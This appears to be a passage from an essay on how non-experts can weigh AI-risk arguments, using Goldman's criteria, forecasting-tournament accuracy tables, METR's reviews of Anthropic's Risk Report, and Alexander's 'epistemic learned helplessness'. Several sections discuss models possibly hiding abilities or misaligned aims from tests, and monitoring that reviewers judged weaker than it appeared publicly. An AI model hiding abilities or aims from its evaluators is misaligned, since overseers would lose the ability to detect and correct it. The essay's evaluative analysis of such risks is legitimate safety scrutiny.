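An outsider who spent a long time deciding which list is more impressive would learn only whether Anthropic means what it says, and sincere people can still be wrong. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field than about one person's finances, because a novice can't detect a shared bias by comparing the field's members. He recommends using interests to choose between experts when one is clearly more compromised than the other. On AI risk, both sides have something to gain, so this evidence favours neither by much.

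### Checking old forecasts

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone living in 2001 could judge whether it was right, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe could look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

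An outsider can't check predictions of human extinction against events, and has to check forecasts of other things instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from its 2022 tournament with events. At the time of the comparison, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of those 38 were about AI's abilities.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
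|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four questions alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

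The tournament's AI experts had also been more worried about extinction than the superforecasters. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how likely they thought the various long-term catastrophes were, so the overall results don't show that events have supported the worried side. That finding combines accuracy on every subject, from AI to nuclear weapons. The people who were most accurate on AI alone may still have been more worried, but four closely related questions would be a poor basis for ranking them.

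Across all the subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On green technology, the experts made larger mistakes. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and the AI specialists happened to work in a field where progress was fast.

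Typical forecasters in both groups also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Even so, forecasting well over three years is only weak evidence that someone can forecast the rest of the century.

The two sides in the 2023 collaboration disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI had overtaken people at most mental work, and exam scores can't settle that question.

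People can easily pick the predictions that suit them from one person's record. Yudkowsky's admirers can quote his correct warning about neural networks, and his critics can quote his mistaken forecast about the village idiot and Einstein. The tournament is more reliable because everyone answered the questions before knowing which answers would turn out to be wrong.

### A reviewer who has seen the hidden pages

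Formal qualifications are one way experts appraise each other, but no university tests people on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A professor of machine learning has shown that they can do research on machine learning. An outsider would learn more from someone who had examined the argument itself, including any parts kept from the public.

In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its current models was low. This is the opposite of the case for AI risk, but readers of the public version still had to decide whether gaps in the text were gaps in the argument.

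Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) organises this argument under eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without the company knowing. A third is that the company's safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment does exist. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition.

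An outsider can find a question to ask even in the table of contents. It lists four supporting claims that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which lead to the conclusion that it is "very unlikely". The claims can support that stronger conclusion together only if they are at least partly independent, like the experts in Goldman's calculation. If a model could hide its aims from every test, that might weaken several of the claims at once.

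Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of the report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

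A reviewer who can compare the two versions can tell some faults apart that a member of the public can't.

| Does the public version support the conclusion? | Does the full version? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The public version leaves out good evidence |
| Yes | No | The public version leaves out bad evidence |
| No | No | The argument is weak, or its authors have still not written down their best evidence |

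METR found even the unredacted version inadequate, so the redactions alone can't explain why the argument was unconvincing. The redactions also made the argument about monitoring look stronger than it was. A reader who assumed that the hidden pages contained the missing support would have been wrong.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, and its staff might have had good evidence that they hadn't written down. A reviewer can reduce this doubt by asking for more material, telling the authors what is missing and reading their revision. METR (2026) had already done something similar for a section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic supplied unpublished material, and METR reviewed both the original text and planned changes to it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated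 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written after the changes, still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. An argument that fails again after its authors have had a chance to repair it is probably weak, at least for now.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in October but rejected much of the support for it. METR relied instead on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will stop holding as the models improve. Officials who knew only that both organisations had called the risk low might not realise that the agreement could end with a more capable model. METR's review also doesn't support the case for AI risk, since a poor argument that something is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous.

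The public still has to trust METR about evidence the public can't see, so Goldman's questions apply to METR too. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. METR reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed during the company's checks. Mother Jones notes that critics doubt whether METR can hold Anthropic to account while it depends on the company's cooperation. But METR also belongs to a small community of people who worry about AI catastrophe, which might make it too hard on a claim of low risk. METR is more credible when it goes against these pressures, as it does when it criticizes a company whose goodwill it needs, or agrees that the risk was low when many of its peers are so alarmed.

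Secrecy was a bigger problem in November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR's terms allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Outsiders can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the redacted evidence.

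Other reviewers may be less independent. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first outside evaluator to work inside the company. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms doing this job shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

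Defenders of the AI risk case could also use a reviewer of this kind. A trusted sceptic could privately hear the details that Nielsen thought too dangerous to publish, or the reasoning that Muehlhauser's colleagues had never written up. The sceptic could then report whether this material filled the gaps in the published arguments.

### Ignoring an argument that you can't refute

An outsider may still face an argument that they can neither refute nor check. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, Alexander (2019) recommends often ignoring such arguments. A friend had complained that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments and won't accept a conclusion even after someone has proved it. Alexander agreed at first, but then decided that believing arguments this way would be "a terrible idea".

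He thought he could out-argue most uneducated people on most subjects, whether or not he was right, and that specialists could do the same to him. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. This ended when he read other eccentric historians. They were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He decided to accept what professional archaeologists believed and stop trying to judge for himself.

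The reasoning is the same as for Goldman's followers. If unsound arguments in some field would convince a reader as often as sound ones, being convinced is no evidence, and the reader should keep their earlier opinion. But if a reader finds 60% of the sound arguments convincing and only 30% of the unsound ones, finding an argument convincing should double their odds that it is sound. Alexander therefore reserves the policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

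Relying on other people's judgement protects people from clever talkers. Alexander suggests that someone who always acts on the best argument they have heard could end up joining a terrorist group, and he approves of doctors who ignore exciting theories until repeated trials have confirmed them. But if everyone behaved like this, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong. He is glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, even though they are more likely to fall for bad ones.

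The policy is harder to follow on AI risk than on ancient history. Alexander could rely on archaeologists, who had studied the evidence and largely agreed. Karnofsky found in 2016 that no field had equivalent expertise on AI risk, and experts in 2026 still disagree. An outsider who relies on AI Impacts' survey would adopt a 5% chance of catastrophe, so they wouldn't be dismissing the risk. Alexander recommends Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so he evidently doesn't think his policy requires people to ignore the subject.

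A doctor who waits for better trials may deprive some patients of a useful drug for a few years, but if the case for AI risk is right, the decisive evidence could arrive too late to use. An official who can't assess that case isn't obliged to support a worldwide ban because of it, and could start with more modest measures that make sense on several views of AI, such as paying for evaluators who don't depend on the companies. Officials should also be as wary of reassuring arguments as of alarming ones, because someone who can't find a mistake in 186 pages about why the risk is low has no more reason to be convinced by them than by "AGI Ruin".
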